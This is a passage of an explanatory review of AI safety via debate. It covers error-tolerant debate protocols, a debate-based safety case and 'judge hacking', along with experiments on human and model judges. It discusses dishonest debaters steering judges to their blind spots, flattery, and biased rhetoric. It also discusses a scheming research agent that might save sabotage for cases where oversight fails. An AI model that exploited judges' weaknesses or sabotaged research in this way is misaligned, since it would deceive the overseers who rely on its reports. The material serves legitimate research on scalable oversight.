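Bob can also use his allowance dishonestly, by replacing correct answers with false ones. Alice then needs an argument with enough support to survive this. The earlier example with 99 papers, 99 findings per paper and 99 measurements per finding has 970,299 leaf questions. If *μ* gives each of them equal weight and *ε* is 0.1%, Bob can rewrite 970 answers:

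| Alice's true claim | Answers Bob must reverse to defeat it | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Every measurement is sound | 1 | Bob |
| Most papers support the conclusion, with 66 out of 99 in favour at every level | 17 × 17 × 17 = 4,913 | Alice |
| Most papers support the conclusion, with all 99 in favour at every level | 50 × 50 × 50 = 125,000 | Alice |

The rule therefore improves soundness but reduces completeness. Like the stability condition in prover-estimator debate, it disadvantages any argument that needs every step to be right.

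Irving is less sure what happens when the debaters have limited computing power. Bob could then use only sets of questions that he can describe efficiently. He might be able to describe "all questions about deadlines that fall on a public holiday", but not a list of a thousand unrelated questions. If people's mistakes follow no simple pattern, Bob might be unable to cover them all, even if there are few of them.

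### Which questions count?

Irving says his protocol is misleading as it stands because he has not specified the distribution *μ*. He considers using either a natural distribution, such as the questions people normally receive, or the distribution of leaf questions people would see after the debaters had learned to play well.

A judge's error rate on ordinary questions could be very different from its error rate in debates. For example, a lawyer might get only 0.1% of ordinary contract questions wrong, all because of a double negative spread over two clauses. Trained debaters might discover this and end 60% of their debates on such questions. The lawyer would then give a wrong answer in 60% of debates, while still meeting the assumption that the judge is rarely wrong on ordinary questions.

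Designers could avoid this mismatch by running the trained debaters and using the questions they ask. But the assumption is then harder to believe, because a dishonest debater has a reason to look for questions that people get wrong. The distribution also changes as the debaters learn, so the lawyer's test results in March may be a poor guide to how well the lawyer will answer the questions asked in June.

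Another problem with the natural distribution is that it may be unknown. Irving notes that with either choice, the limit on human error remains an assumption.

### Using a copy of Bob

Bob's set of rejected questions could be far too large to write down. If questions can be 100 bits long, a complete list would need an entry for each of about 10³⁰ possible questions. Irving suggests replacing the list with a frozen copy of Bob, called Cliff:

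1. The debate starts with a question, and the system saves a copy of Bob as Cliff.
2. Anyone can find out whether a human answer is open to rejection by asking Cliff about that question. Cliff returns to his saved state after each answer, so he can't adapt to earlier ones.
3. The system draws random questions from *μ* and checks that Cliff doesn't reject too many.
4. Alice and Bob debate. Bob can rewrite a human answer only if Cliff rejects it.

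The check in step 3 needs no human time, since only Cliff has to answer. A copy that rejected more than 0.1% of questions would have less than a 5% chance of rejecting none of 3,000 random questions. A copy that rejected exactly 0.1%, the most allowed, would reject three of them on average, so a practical test would have to tolerate a few rejections.

Cliff has to decide what he would reject anywhere in the tree before the debate has shown which parts matter. Irving considers building up Cliff's decisions gradually as the debate moves down the tree, but he doesn't know how to do this. Different branches can lead to the same question, so one can't simply give each branch its own share of the allowance.

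### Can anyone measure ε?

In the comments on Irving's post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could verify *ε* by experiment. Many of the questions that designers want people to answer have no independent source of correct answers to check against.

Irving suggested two approaches. One is to put more resources into judging a sample of questions. For example, a single lawyer could answer 2,000 questions in five minutes each, and a team of specialists could then spend a day on each. If the team disagreed with the lawyer on two questions, that would suggest an error rate of around 0.1%. This approach requires knowing *μ*, which Irving concedes is hard, and it misses any mistake that the specialists share with the lawyer.

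Irving's other approach is for designers to increase *ε* until the system stops making progress on some useful task, then reduce it slightly. He admitted that this "isn't amazing", but expected that people would have to set several safety parameters this way. The result is the largest margin that still allows progress on that task, which may still be smaller than people's true error rate.

Dai's second objection was that true claims might not win. He imagined replacing human judgement with an oracle that determines whether any given computer program will eventually stop. Alice claims that a particular program stops, and *μ* weights all programs equally. Only a tiny fraction of programs are related to hers, so Bob can reject the oracle's answers about all of those. Alice then loses unless she can prove her claim without the oracle.

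The same thing can happen to the 99 papers. If *μ* covers ten million questions about all of medicine, an *ε* of 0.1% lets Bob change 10,000 answers. He needs to change only 4,913 to defeat the claim with 66 out of 99 in favour at every level, so Alice loses with an argument that was strong enough before. The wider the range of questions in *μ*, the more of his allowance Bob can concentrate on one debate.

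Dai asked whether Bob would choose his set after seeing the question. In the version with Cliff, he does, because the system makes the copy after the debate has started. Making Bob choose earlier would stop him from targeting one claim, but he would then have to know people's weaknesses on every subject a debate might cover. In his reply, Irving discussed only how to set *ε* and did not answer this objection.

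Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, argued that the theory needs a much more detailed account of human error. People make more mistakes when they are tired, ill, rushed or stressed, and their mistakes also depend on their skills and how hard the task is for them. Some of these causes lead to mostly random errors, but manipulation, such as flattery, can bias errors in a direction the manipulator chooses.

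In Irving's model, the human's answer depends only on the question. But a lawyer might answer a plain question about a clause correctly and get it wrong after a debater has flattered them. To cover this, the theory would have to treat everything the lawyer has just read as part of the question. There would then be far more questions to consider, many of which nobody had ever asked.

### What a safety case needs from the judge

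A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The goal is to rule out that the agent sabotages the research, for example by reporting false results.

The plan is to train the agent through debate and keep training it while it is in use. The developer would have to show that the agent has learned to play the debate game well, that playing well means mostly giving correct answers, that this stays true during use, and that the company can tolerate the remaining errors.

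A debater that plays well gives correct answers only if the judge rewards them. In this plan, a model trained to imitate human judges decides the debates. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out over training. If a judge picks the wrong winner 20% of the time at random, the honest debater still wins 80% of debates on every question and gets more reward than a dishonest one. But if the judge always picks the wrong winner on a particular fifth of the questions, the agent learns to give wrong answers to those questions.

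The developer therefore has to limit systematic error in two places:

| What the developer must show | Possible evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Human judges are close enough to the truth | Trial debates on questions with known answers, such as maths problems | The results may not carry over to questions whose answers nobody can check |
| The model is close enough to the human judges | Tests showing that it lacks the ability to scheme or deceive | A more capable model might have these abilities and misrepresent human judgement on purpose |

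These errors can add up. If people are wrong about 1% of questions and the model's answers differ from theirs on another 2%, the model can be wrong on 3%.

For questions without known answers, Buhl and colleagues suggest checking whether human judgements look roughly reasonable and whether known biases affect them. This would miss any bias that nobody has identified. They also say it is hard to know what level of systematic error would be low enough. UK AISI has separately called for testing such methods with human participants where language models aren't yet capable enough to carry them out.

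Answering every leaf question correctly would not be enough either, because a debater can change the meaning of a term between branches, as in the iceberg debate. People who see only one leaf may never notice. Cross-examination could catch the change, but prover-estimator debate, the protocol Buhl and colleagues have in mind, doesn't include it.

They propose several ways to reduce the demands on the judge. Their agent works only on conceptual and empirical questions about AI research, where they expect people to be less biased than on value judgements. Developers could also give judges better tools, experiment with the number and type of judges, or let debaters block claims that people are likely to get wrong. Blocking works only for known kinds of mistakes, whereas Irving's rule is meant for mistakes in unknown places.

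Buhl and colleagues also treat every remaining error as if it led to the worst possible outcome, because nobody can tell where the judge fails and a scheming agent might save its harmful actions for those cases. They rely on limits such as an offline data centre to keep the total damage small. Even so, they expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the safety case, and they say that no one can yet make a strong argument based on their sketch.

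### Juries with different blind spots

Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata call exploiting a judge's errors "judge hacking". According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, the three show in a 2026 paper on recursive debate that systematic judge errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argue from theory that diverse juries could reduce the risk.

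In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, a talk at Cambridge, Voudouris (2026) called "debate-by-jury" a partial remedy for a judge's systematic mistakes, because a jury helps when its members' errors are relatively uncorrelated but can amplify a bias they share.

Diversity among jurors matters more than their number. For example, three jurors might each be wrong about 10% of questions. If they are wrong about the same questions, their majority is also wrong about 10%, and adding jurors of the same kind doesn't change that. If no two of them are wrong about the same question, their majority is never wrong. A dishonest debater can still find questions that one juror gets wrong, but the other two will outvote that juror.

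Jurors are unlikely to divide up their mistakes so neatly. Suppose instead a million leaf questions and eleven jurors, each wrong about a different random 10% of the questions. The majority is then wrong about roughly 0.03% of them, which still leaves about 300 questions on which the debaters can fool the jury. It would take 23 such jurors to bring the expected number below one.

Voudouris and colleagues argue that debate needs this kind of worst-case reliability on every claim a dishonest debater could lead the judge to. Experiments measure only average performance when each debater defends a statement chosen in advance. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* acknowledges this limitation in its own tests of juries.

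The paper by Voudouris and colleagues also raises several open questions about how to design a jury:

- **Confidence.** A jury could give more weight to confident members, but this helps only if confident jurors are right more often.
- **Diversity.** Jurors with different jobs or backgrounds may still share a mistaken belief, so designers need to know which differences separate their errors.
- **Deliberation.** A juror who has noticed a flaw can tell the others about it. But jurors may also give in to the majority, which makes their votes less independent.
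- **Mixed juries.** People and language models may have different blind spots, although models that learned from human writing may also have learned human mistakes.

### Measuring sensitivity and bias

A judge who accepts a false claim may be unable to tell it from a true one, or may accept most claims. Signal detection theory, a model that psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, separates these two problems. One proposal applies the theory to debate judges by treating each subclaim as a separate test.

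The calculation uses two rates. The hit rate is the share of true subclaims that the judge accepts, and the false alarm rate is the share of false subclaims that the judge accepts. A function *z* converts each rate into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so that *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(84.1%) is 1 and *z*(97.7%) is 2. Then:

- sensitivity, *d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)
- bias, *c* = −½ × [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false alarm rate)].

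A sensitivity of 0 means the judge accepts true and false subclaims equally often. A negative *c* means the judge leans towards accepting subclaims, and a positive *c* towards rejecting them. "Bias" here has a narrower meaning than in phrases such as "confirmation bias".

| Judge | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Sensitivity | Bias | Accuracy if half the subclaims are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
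| Neutral | 84.1% | 15.9% | 2 | 0 | 84.1% |
| Trusting | 97.7% | 50.0% | 2 | −1 | 73.9% |
| Sceptical | 50.0% | 2.3% | 2 | 1 | 73.9% |

All three judges are equally good at telling true subclaims from false ones. If an experiment recorded only accuracy, the trusting and sceptical judges would get the same score even though they make opposite mistakes.

Under the proposal, judges also rate their confidence in each answer. Meta-*d′* measures how well these ratings separate right answers from wrong ones. If meta-*d′* is much lower than *d′*, the judge can often recognise a false subclaim but has little idea when to trust their own judgement. Feedback on past answers might help such a judge, and giving extra weight to their confident votes would be unwise.

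The proposal also includes training a separate model to predict which subclaims are likely to exploit a human bias. The system could then hide those subclaims from the judge or show them with a warning. It is unclear whether a model can reliably recognise manipulation in a long debate. It could miss too much and give judges false reassurance, or flag too much and block honest arguments.

Designers can correct a jury's bias towards acceptance by requiring more votes to accept a claim. Suppose each of eleven jurors accepts 95% of true claims and 60% of false ones, and they err independently. A simple majority accepts nearly all the true claims but also 75% of the false ones. If acceptance requires nine votes, the jury accepts 98.5% of the true claims and only 12% of the false ones.

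Requiring more votes doesn't help if the jurors share their errors. If all eleven jurors accept the same 60% of false claims, the jury accepts that 60% whether it requires six votes or nine. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) also links shared errors to the number of votes to require.

Sensitivity is also an average, so it can hide a systematic error. A judge might accept 90% of true subclaims and 10% of false ones on most topics, for a *d′* of about 2.6, but have those rates reversed on 5% of topics, for a *d′* of about −2.6. The overall *d′* would still be about 2.2, which looks good. To find the 5%, researchers would have to test each topic separately, using subclaims whose truth they already know. A dishonest debater would only have to find one of those topics and steer the debate to it.

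## Do people judge debates as the theory assumes?

In most experiments, people judge more accurately after a debate than after hearing from a single adviser, but they make far more mistakes than the theory allows. The 2018 proof assumes that the judge answers the leaf question correctly, whatever they believed beforehand, and that refuting one point is enough to win. Experimenters have mostly taken a simpler measurement of how often people pick the right answer after reading a whole debate.

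### Debates about stories the judge hasn't read

*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) reports early experiments that used multiple-choice questions about long texts. People who knew a text wrote one argument for the correct answer and one for a wrong answer. The judges had not read the full text, and seeing both arguments did not help them choose correctly.

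In that format, neither side can reply to the other. The group therefore added a round of counterarguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). Judges did about equally well with and without the arguments, and Parrish and colleagues concluded that debate isn't a helpful format for this kind of question.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had more success with longer debates in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. They took hard questions about science fiction stories from QuALITY and recruited 19 people, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, as both debaters and judges. The debaters could read the story, while the judge saw only the question, two possible answers, the arguments and short quotations. The judge could also ask questions and decide when to end the debate.

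The comparison condition was consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer and the judge questions them. The expert's answer is right half the time. Michael and colleagues describe this as a worst case of ordinary training with human feedback, because the expert may defend a wrong answer with no opponent to object.

| Who argued | Format | Judgements | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
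| People | Debate | 154 | 84% |
| People | Consultancy | 96 | 74% |
| GPT-4 | Debate | 87 | 78% |
| GPT-4 | Consultancy | 76 | 80% |

The ten-point difference between human debate and human consultancy is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). Michael and colleagues also added consultancy several months after they started collecting debates, so the two groups are not perfectly matched.

Debate made no difference when GPT-4 argued, partly because it was unconvincing when it defended wrong answers. As a consultant defending a wrong answer, it fooled judges 13% of the time, compared with 40% for human consultants.

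Michael and colleagues asked judges for probabilities and scored them with a formula. A judge who gave the correct answer a probability *p*, after choosing to continue *t* times, scored

log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*.

A judge who is 80% sure of the right answer after two extra rounds scores −0.42. One who is 99% sure of the wrong answer scores about −6.6 before any deduction for length. Stopping at the start with a probability of 50% scores −1. The average was −0.89 in human debates but below −1 in the other three conditions, so judges in those three would have scored better on average by stopping at the start. They were right most of the time, but they lost more points to overconfidence and long sessions than they gained from being right.

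In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of question with language models as debaters. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model picked the most persuasive one. The researchers selected the 21 human judges from a group of 30 for agreeing with one another and explaining their decisions well.

Across 953 judgements in the final test, people were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy. They were right 60% of the time when they saw only the question and the two answers. Judges who could ask questions during the debate did no better than judges who read a finished transcript. Khan and colleagues had expected questions to help by letting a judge steer the debate towards whatever was still unclear.

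When a judge chose the wrong answer after a debate, the most common reason was a weak argument from the honest debater, who had usually picked poor quotations.

### What a checked quotation proves

In both experiments, the judge could rely on the quotations without trusting either debater. Michael and colleagues allowed up to 250 characters of exact quotation in each 750-character argument, and their website highlighted the quoted text. Khan and colleagues used software that compared each quotation with the story and marked it as verified if it matched. They told judges to trust only verified quotations.

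The check serves the same purpose as the rule in the handwritten-digit experiment that stopped debaters from lying about a pixel's colour. Khan and colleagues say that without the check, a dishonest debater could invent a version of the story in which its answer is correct, and the judge would have no way to find out.

However, the software checks only that the words appear in the story. Suppose the question is why a captain abandoned her ship, and Alice quotes the captain saying "The engines are dead". The judge now knows that the story contains this line, but not whether the captain was lying or whether someone repaired the engines a page later.

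Bob can settle the matter by quoting the later page. If he says nothing, the judge has to infer that no such page exists.

Judges made many inferences of this kind because they saw very little of the text. On average, human debates revealed 3.5% of the story and human consultancies revealed 5.8%. Michael and colleagues suggest that consultants have to quote more because judges have no reason to believe them. In a debate, even a claim without a quotation becomes more believable when the opponent fails to refute it.

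These results therefore apply to questions where both sides accept some record as genuine. Khan and colleagues expect other fields to need other kinds of evidence, such as experimental data in physics. They also point out that a strong model may know things from training that it can't easily cite and no tool can easily check.

### Claims that people already have opinions about

Michael and colleagues ran debates about the plots of obscure science fiction stories, which few people have views about. In 91% of these debates, the judge's starting probability was within five points of 50%. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) instead used COVID-19, a subject on which people disagree strongly.

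The study used 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific articles. The judges, chosen from 650 candidates, were 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 with sceptical views. Each judge first said whether a claim was true, then took part in three rounds of debate or consultancy, and then answered again. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, and had relevant sources to cite. There were 448 sessions of each format.

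| Judges' general views | Format | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | Debate | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Mainstream | Consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | Debate | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Sceptical | Consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Overall, judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Debate raised accuracy by seven points among both mainstream and sceptical judges. Rahman and colleagues report that it helped mainstream judges most, because their final accuracy was 15.2 points higher with debate than with consultancy, compared with 4.7 points for sceptical judges. The gap is larger for mainstream judges because consultancy made them less accurate and made sceptical judges more accurate.

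When a single adviser, called a consultant, argued against a judge's correct answer, the judge ended the session with that answer only 49% of the time.

People were less likely to correct a mistake when they felt sure of it. Judges who were at least 70% confident in a wrong answer corrected it in a third of debates, compared with 62% for judges who were no more than 40% confident. Very confident judges corrected their mistakes slightly more often in consultancy than in debate, although the difference may be due to chance.

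Comparing sceptical and mainstream judges reveals less about false beliefs than it seems to, because the sceptical judges were almost as accurate as the mainstream ones before the debates began. Someone who distrusts official advice about masks can still correctly believe that homemade masks work less well than surgical ones.

### Belief bias

Belief bias can lead a judge to accept a bad argument because they agree with its conclusion. An example is the argument "All mammals breathe air, and whales breathe air, so whales are mammals". The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow from the premises, since the same reasoning would show that sparrows are mammals. Someone who already knows that whales are mammals may not notice the error.

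The opposite mistake is to reject a good inference because its conclusion sounds wrong. "Everything with wings can fly, and penguins have wings, so penguins can fly" has a false premise, but the conclusion follows. When a debate ends in a dispute about an inference, the judge has to separate whether the conclusion follows from whether it is true. This may be easier in the debate about functors, where most people have no opinion about the conclusion, than in a debate about a familiar subject.

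In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues cite several psychological studies of how prior beliefs affect judgement. In one, published in *Cognition* in 2026, Deans-Browne and Singmann report that how good an everyday argument seems to people depends more on their prior beliefs than on the argument's actual quality.

Professional experience doesn't prevent such errors. Liu and colleagues cite research in which trained court judges gave too much weight to the first information they received and made mistakes in statistical reasoning.

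Searching for more evidence doesn't always help either, because people may look for evidence that supports what they already think. Recchia and colleagues asked 106 people to judge GPT-4's answers to 48 hard questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. After doing their own research online, people became more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. The model also gave half of them research guidance, but this made no overall difference.

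In a smaller experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people four questions each and let them talk to GPT-3.5. Half of the people also saw a one-turn debate, with a model-written argument for each possible answer. Those who saw the debate were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who didn't. The model was right 75% of the time by itself, so people in either group would have done at least as well by accepting its answer.

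### Can a debate correct a false belief?

Carro and colleagues tested this more directly. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten subjects in science and technology, such as quantum computers, black holes and supersonic aircraft. One statement in each pair was true, and the other matched a common misunderstanding of the subject.

For example, someone might believe that no one has ever built an aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. That person will probably also accept that the United States only funded exploratory research into supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s, when in fact it banned such flights.

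Participants first chose between two general statements about the subject, which showed whether their general belief was true or false. They then chose between the two specific statements and said how confident they were. After that, they read a debate or questioned a consultant, and answered again. Each person took part in only one session and was told not to look anything up.

Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, with three turns of up to 100 words each. The debaters relied on information from the model's training, not on a text hidden from the judge.

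The human experiments had 507 participants across five conditions, but the main result comes from the 92 people in the first row of this table:

| Condition | Judgements | Right before | Right after | Average confidence before | Average confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58 | 68 |
| Debate, then a question about a related topic | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 53 | 57 |
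| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57 | 73 |

Only the gain in the first row is statistically significant (p = 0.028). Consultancy made people much more confident without making them more accurate.

The second condition tests whether correcting one belief also corrects others. A person might read the debate about the 1970s ban, then answer a question about whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. The result is in the expected direction, but it is too uncertain to show that other beliefs were corrected.

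Debate led 19 of the 54 people who started with the wrong answer to switch to the right one, and four of the 38 who started with the right answer to switch to the wrong one.

Even so, 57.6% is a low score for a choice between two statements. With 92 people, the margin of error is about ten points, so the result doesn't clearly show that judges did better than chance after the debate. The gain looks large partly because the judges started well below 50%, after the researchers deliberately made the false statements plausible. The consultancy group started ten points higher, which left it slightly less room to improve.

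The people with a false general belief come closest to the kind of judge that would be a problem for the theory. The debate condition included 45 of them, and their accuracy rose from 20% to 44%. Of the 36 who began with the wrong specific answer, 13 corrected it and 23 did not. Because the group is small, its gain isn't significant after adjustment for the number of tests.

### Votes and discussions

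Carro and colleagues also tested juries, which the theory recommends when jurors' errors differ enough. They used the answers they had already collected to form 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate but had not voted together.

The accuracy of a simple majority vote rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When each vote counted in proportion to the person's stated confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest figure in the human experiments.

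Most of this improvement seems to come from the debate rather than the vote. In a largely overlapping pool of judges, individuals were right 61.3% of the time after a debate, so voting added little. If three judges with that accuracy made independent mistakes, their majority would be right about 67% of the time. The observed figure was 62.5%, which may mean that the judges shared some mistakes, but 72 groups are too few to be sure.

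The confidence-weighted vote after the debate was right 86% of the time in groups where most members had started with a true general belief, but only 44% of the time where most had started with a false one. This looks like a systematic error that the jurors shared.

Discussion did little to improve people's accuracy. In one condition, people discussed the debate in small groups for three to ten minutes, and their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. In another, each person talked with two language models that argued for opposite answers, and accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be due to chance.

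The judges' confidence was a useful but limited guide to their accuracy. Among judgements with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100, 74% were correct. Raising the threshold to 85 left just over a quarter of the judgements, and a quarter of those were still wrong. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, 94% of judgements with at least 75% confidence were correct, but those judges had more training and could rely on verified quotations.

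### The same debates with model judges

Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to language models, in experiments that produced more than 75,000 judgements. Without any instructions about what to believe, the models' accuracy changed as follows:

| Judge | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
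| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma are statistically significant. The larger models already knew most of the answers, so they had little to learn from a debate.

To imitate people with false beliefs, Carro and colleagues gave the models instructions that described a false general belief. They also told the models to change their view if the debate gave them strong reasons. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 13% of the time before a debate and 8% after it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 4% to 20%. The researchers acknowledge that these results may partly reflect how each model balanced the two instructions.

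Groups of models tended to follow the majority. In discussions among seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in a correct minority gave up their answer 16.5% of the time, compared with 8.6% for those in a wrong minority. In groups that mixed several models, judges in a correct minority gave up their answer less often (11.1%) than those in a wrong minority (27.8%). The mixed groups also had a variety of fictional personal backgrounds, so it's unclear whether the mix of models or the backgrounds helped.

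Carro and colleagues list other limits that apply to the human results too. The questions depend on unfamiliar facts, not on long reasoning. The researchers wrote the statements themselves, and no experts checked them. The gap in ability between the debaters and the stronger model judges was small.

### Does the way people argue affect the verdict?

In the theory, a verdict depends on whether a debater's statements are correct. Liu and colleagues tested whether style also matters, using debates about four detective stories with known culprits. The judges hadn't read the stories, and the researchers instructed the AI debaters not to invent facts. Each of 369 people judged one debate, either in its plain form or with one side arguing in a style designed to exploit a human bias.

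The style shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it. The researchers kept only arguments that had already changed at least one language model's verdict, so this figure isn't an estimate of how much ordinary rhetoric matters.

People who noticed the tactic were less likely to fall for it. Only 30% correctly identified the biased side, and they chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else.

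Judges were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and only 41% when it spoke second. But each of the four stories had the same speaking order throughout, so the difference may come partly from the stories themselves.

Among judges who explained their decisions, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. This doesn't prove that telling judges to look at physical evidence would help, since people who notice it may already be better judges. Liu and colleagues suggest testing checklists, which have made decisions more consistent between judges in court.

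### Single steps and single refutations

None of these experiments measured how reliably people check one small step. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, for example, judges read up to 900 words of argument and weighed all of it.

The best evidence about checking comes from the mistakes that Michael and colleagues analysed. Their percentages correspond to about 24 debates in which the judge chose the wrong answer, and a debate could have several causes of failure:

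| What went wrong | Share of wrong debates |
|---|---|
| The honest debater failed to present important evidence | 46% |
| The judge missed a clear argument by the honest debater | 38% |
| The dishonest debater appealed to a false intuition of the judge's | 29% |
| The judge stopped after one round | 25% |
| The judge misread the question | 17% |

The theory rules out the failures in the second and last rows. A judge might fail in these ways less often with a single leaf question, because there would be less to read. But a judge who sees a quotation without the surrounding debate may be more likely to misunderstand it.

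Judges who stopped after one round felt certain and decided before the other side could answer. Under the 2018 rules, the judge decides only after the debaters have made all their statements. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring a second round, and another whenever the judge changes their mind.

Experiments also haven't tested whether people will declare a debater the winner for refuting just one of the opponent's claims. Michael and colleagues left this rule out because an honest debater can misread a story and say something false. They instead told judges to work out which answer the question's author had marked as correct.

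Judges developed a weaker version of the rule anyway, usually deciding against a debater they caught in an obvious lie. But this sometimes led them to the wrong answer. In some debates, the dishonest debater convinced the judge that the honest one had lied. In at least one, the honest debater lied on purpose, thinking it would help.

A strict rule therefore works only if honest debaters rarely make mistakes. Michael and colleagues expect it to become more useful as debaters improve. An experiment could test how good the debaters must be before punishing every exposed falsehood makes verdicts more accurate.

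### What nobody has tested with human judges

The largest gap in the evidence is on arguments with many steps. In the experiments on reading comprehension, COVID-19 and technology, the judge could read the whole exchange in a few minutes. None of these experiments followed a chain of disputed subclaims down to a leaf question and then measured whether the verdict on the original claim was right. The 2020 physics debates between people did follow such chains, but their main purpose was to find weaknesses in the rules.

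These experiments don't include long arguments, so they can't show how people respond to obfuscated ones. A judge who is right 88% of the time in debates about short stories might do much worse with a 1,000-step argument that contains one hidden flaw. The experiments also don't show whether people would accept a conclusion about a huge computation after checking one small part of it, as the PSPACE result requires.

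Human judges also haven't faced debaters trained at length on human verdicts to win. Michael and colleagues used human debaters with limited practice. Khan and colleagues selected the most persuasive of several arguments. Rahman and colleagues used ordinary models with instructions, as did Carro and colleagues. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) did train debaters to win, but the judge was a language model.

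Liu and colleagues told their models which tactics to use and did not study whether models would discover such tactics through training. Khan and colleagues note that their debaters had already received training that encourages honesty, so the results may not apply to a deceptive model.

Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their debaters may have missed a winning dishonest strategy. Reading the transcripts can't rule this out, because someone would have to invent the strategy and then guess whether the judge would have believed it. They think searching for such strategies may only become practical once AI systems can debate well, which is one reason they want to start building AI debaters.

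## Do language models judge debates as the theory assumes?

Language models are fast enough to meet the theory's limit on computing time, but they make mistakes that the theory assumes a judge won't make. They sometimes misjudge a single logical step even after a debater has pointed out the error in it, and debaters trained against them can learn to exploit their weaknesses. Debate still makes the models' verdicts more accurate in some conditions.

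### Why models stand in for people

Researchers use models as judges mainly because people are slow and expensive. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) made about 5 million calls to language models for *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, whereas Michael and colleagues collected 413 human judgements in their reading experiment. Training debaters also takes many verdicts.

Researchers usually imitate a person supervising a more capable system by making the judge a weaker model than the debaters. They can then study a gap in ability without hiding evidence from the judge.

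Brown-Cohen and Kenton think AI companies could naturally come to use each generation of models to judge the next. If they do, experiments with model judges would test something close to the real system.

### A fast judge that still makes mistakes

The amount of arithmetic a language model does for each word it reads or writes grows no faster than a fixed power of the text's length. If its answer also has a length limit, the model counts as a polynomial-time judge.

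The judge H in the 2018 theorem is an algorithm that suits the particular problem and applies its rule correctly every time. A language model uses the same general-purpose network for every problem and may not follow its instructions. It can also give different verdicts on the same debate, because its output is partly random. Brown-Cohen and Kenton therefore average eight verdicts from their judge on each debate.

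Kenton and colleagues examined 24 debates in which Gemini 1.5 Pro, their strongest judge, chose the wrong answer. Twelve of these came from PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles that give simple statements, such as "Fae is a cat", and ask what follows from them. In 11 of the 12, the judge made a logical error of its own. The losing debater had often identified the flaw in the other side's argument, but the judge didn't act on it. A short program could check the logical steps in these puzzles without error.

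The other 12 debates came from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Six of the questions were ambiguous, and the dishonest debater won by choosing an interpretation that suited its answer. In two others, the judge was inattentive and the dishonest debater got it to focus on only part of the question. Kenton and colleagues looked only at debates that had gone wrong, so these figures don't show how often judges fail.

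The judges often favoured the answer in a particular position, and this bias was stronger in debates than in the other formats. Asking judges to reason step by step before giving a verdict did not improve their accuracy and sometimes reduced it. Kenton and colleagues suspect that a weak judge that works through the problem alone may ignore the debaters' better reasoning.

### Debate with and without hidden information

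Kenton and colleagues' study is a useful baseline because it covered nine tasks with 128 questions each, while most earlier work used only one reading task. In the main experiments, Gemini 1.5 Pro played both debaters over three rounds, with a limit of 150 words per turn. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro. All four are now several generations behind the strongest models.

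In three of the tasks, the judge could see only the passages that the debaters quoted from an article. Five others tested knowledge, mathematics or logic, with nothing hidden from the judge. The last task combined text with images, and only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge it.

The most demanding comparison is between judging a debate and answering the question without help:

| Judge | Debate compared with no help, when an article is hidden | Debate compared with no help, when nothing is hidden |
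|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from the arguments. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the same abilities as the debaters, so when no information was hidden from it, their arguments could add little to what it could work out alone. The two judges of intermediate ability are the best test of a weaker judge supervising a stronger model, and debate gave them little or no advantage when no information was hidden from them.

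Even in tasks where debate judges could not see the article, every judge did better when given the article than when judging a debate about it. Much of the benefit of debate in these tasks may therefore come from the debaters finding relevant passages.

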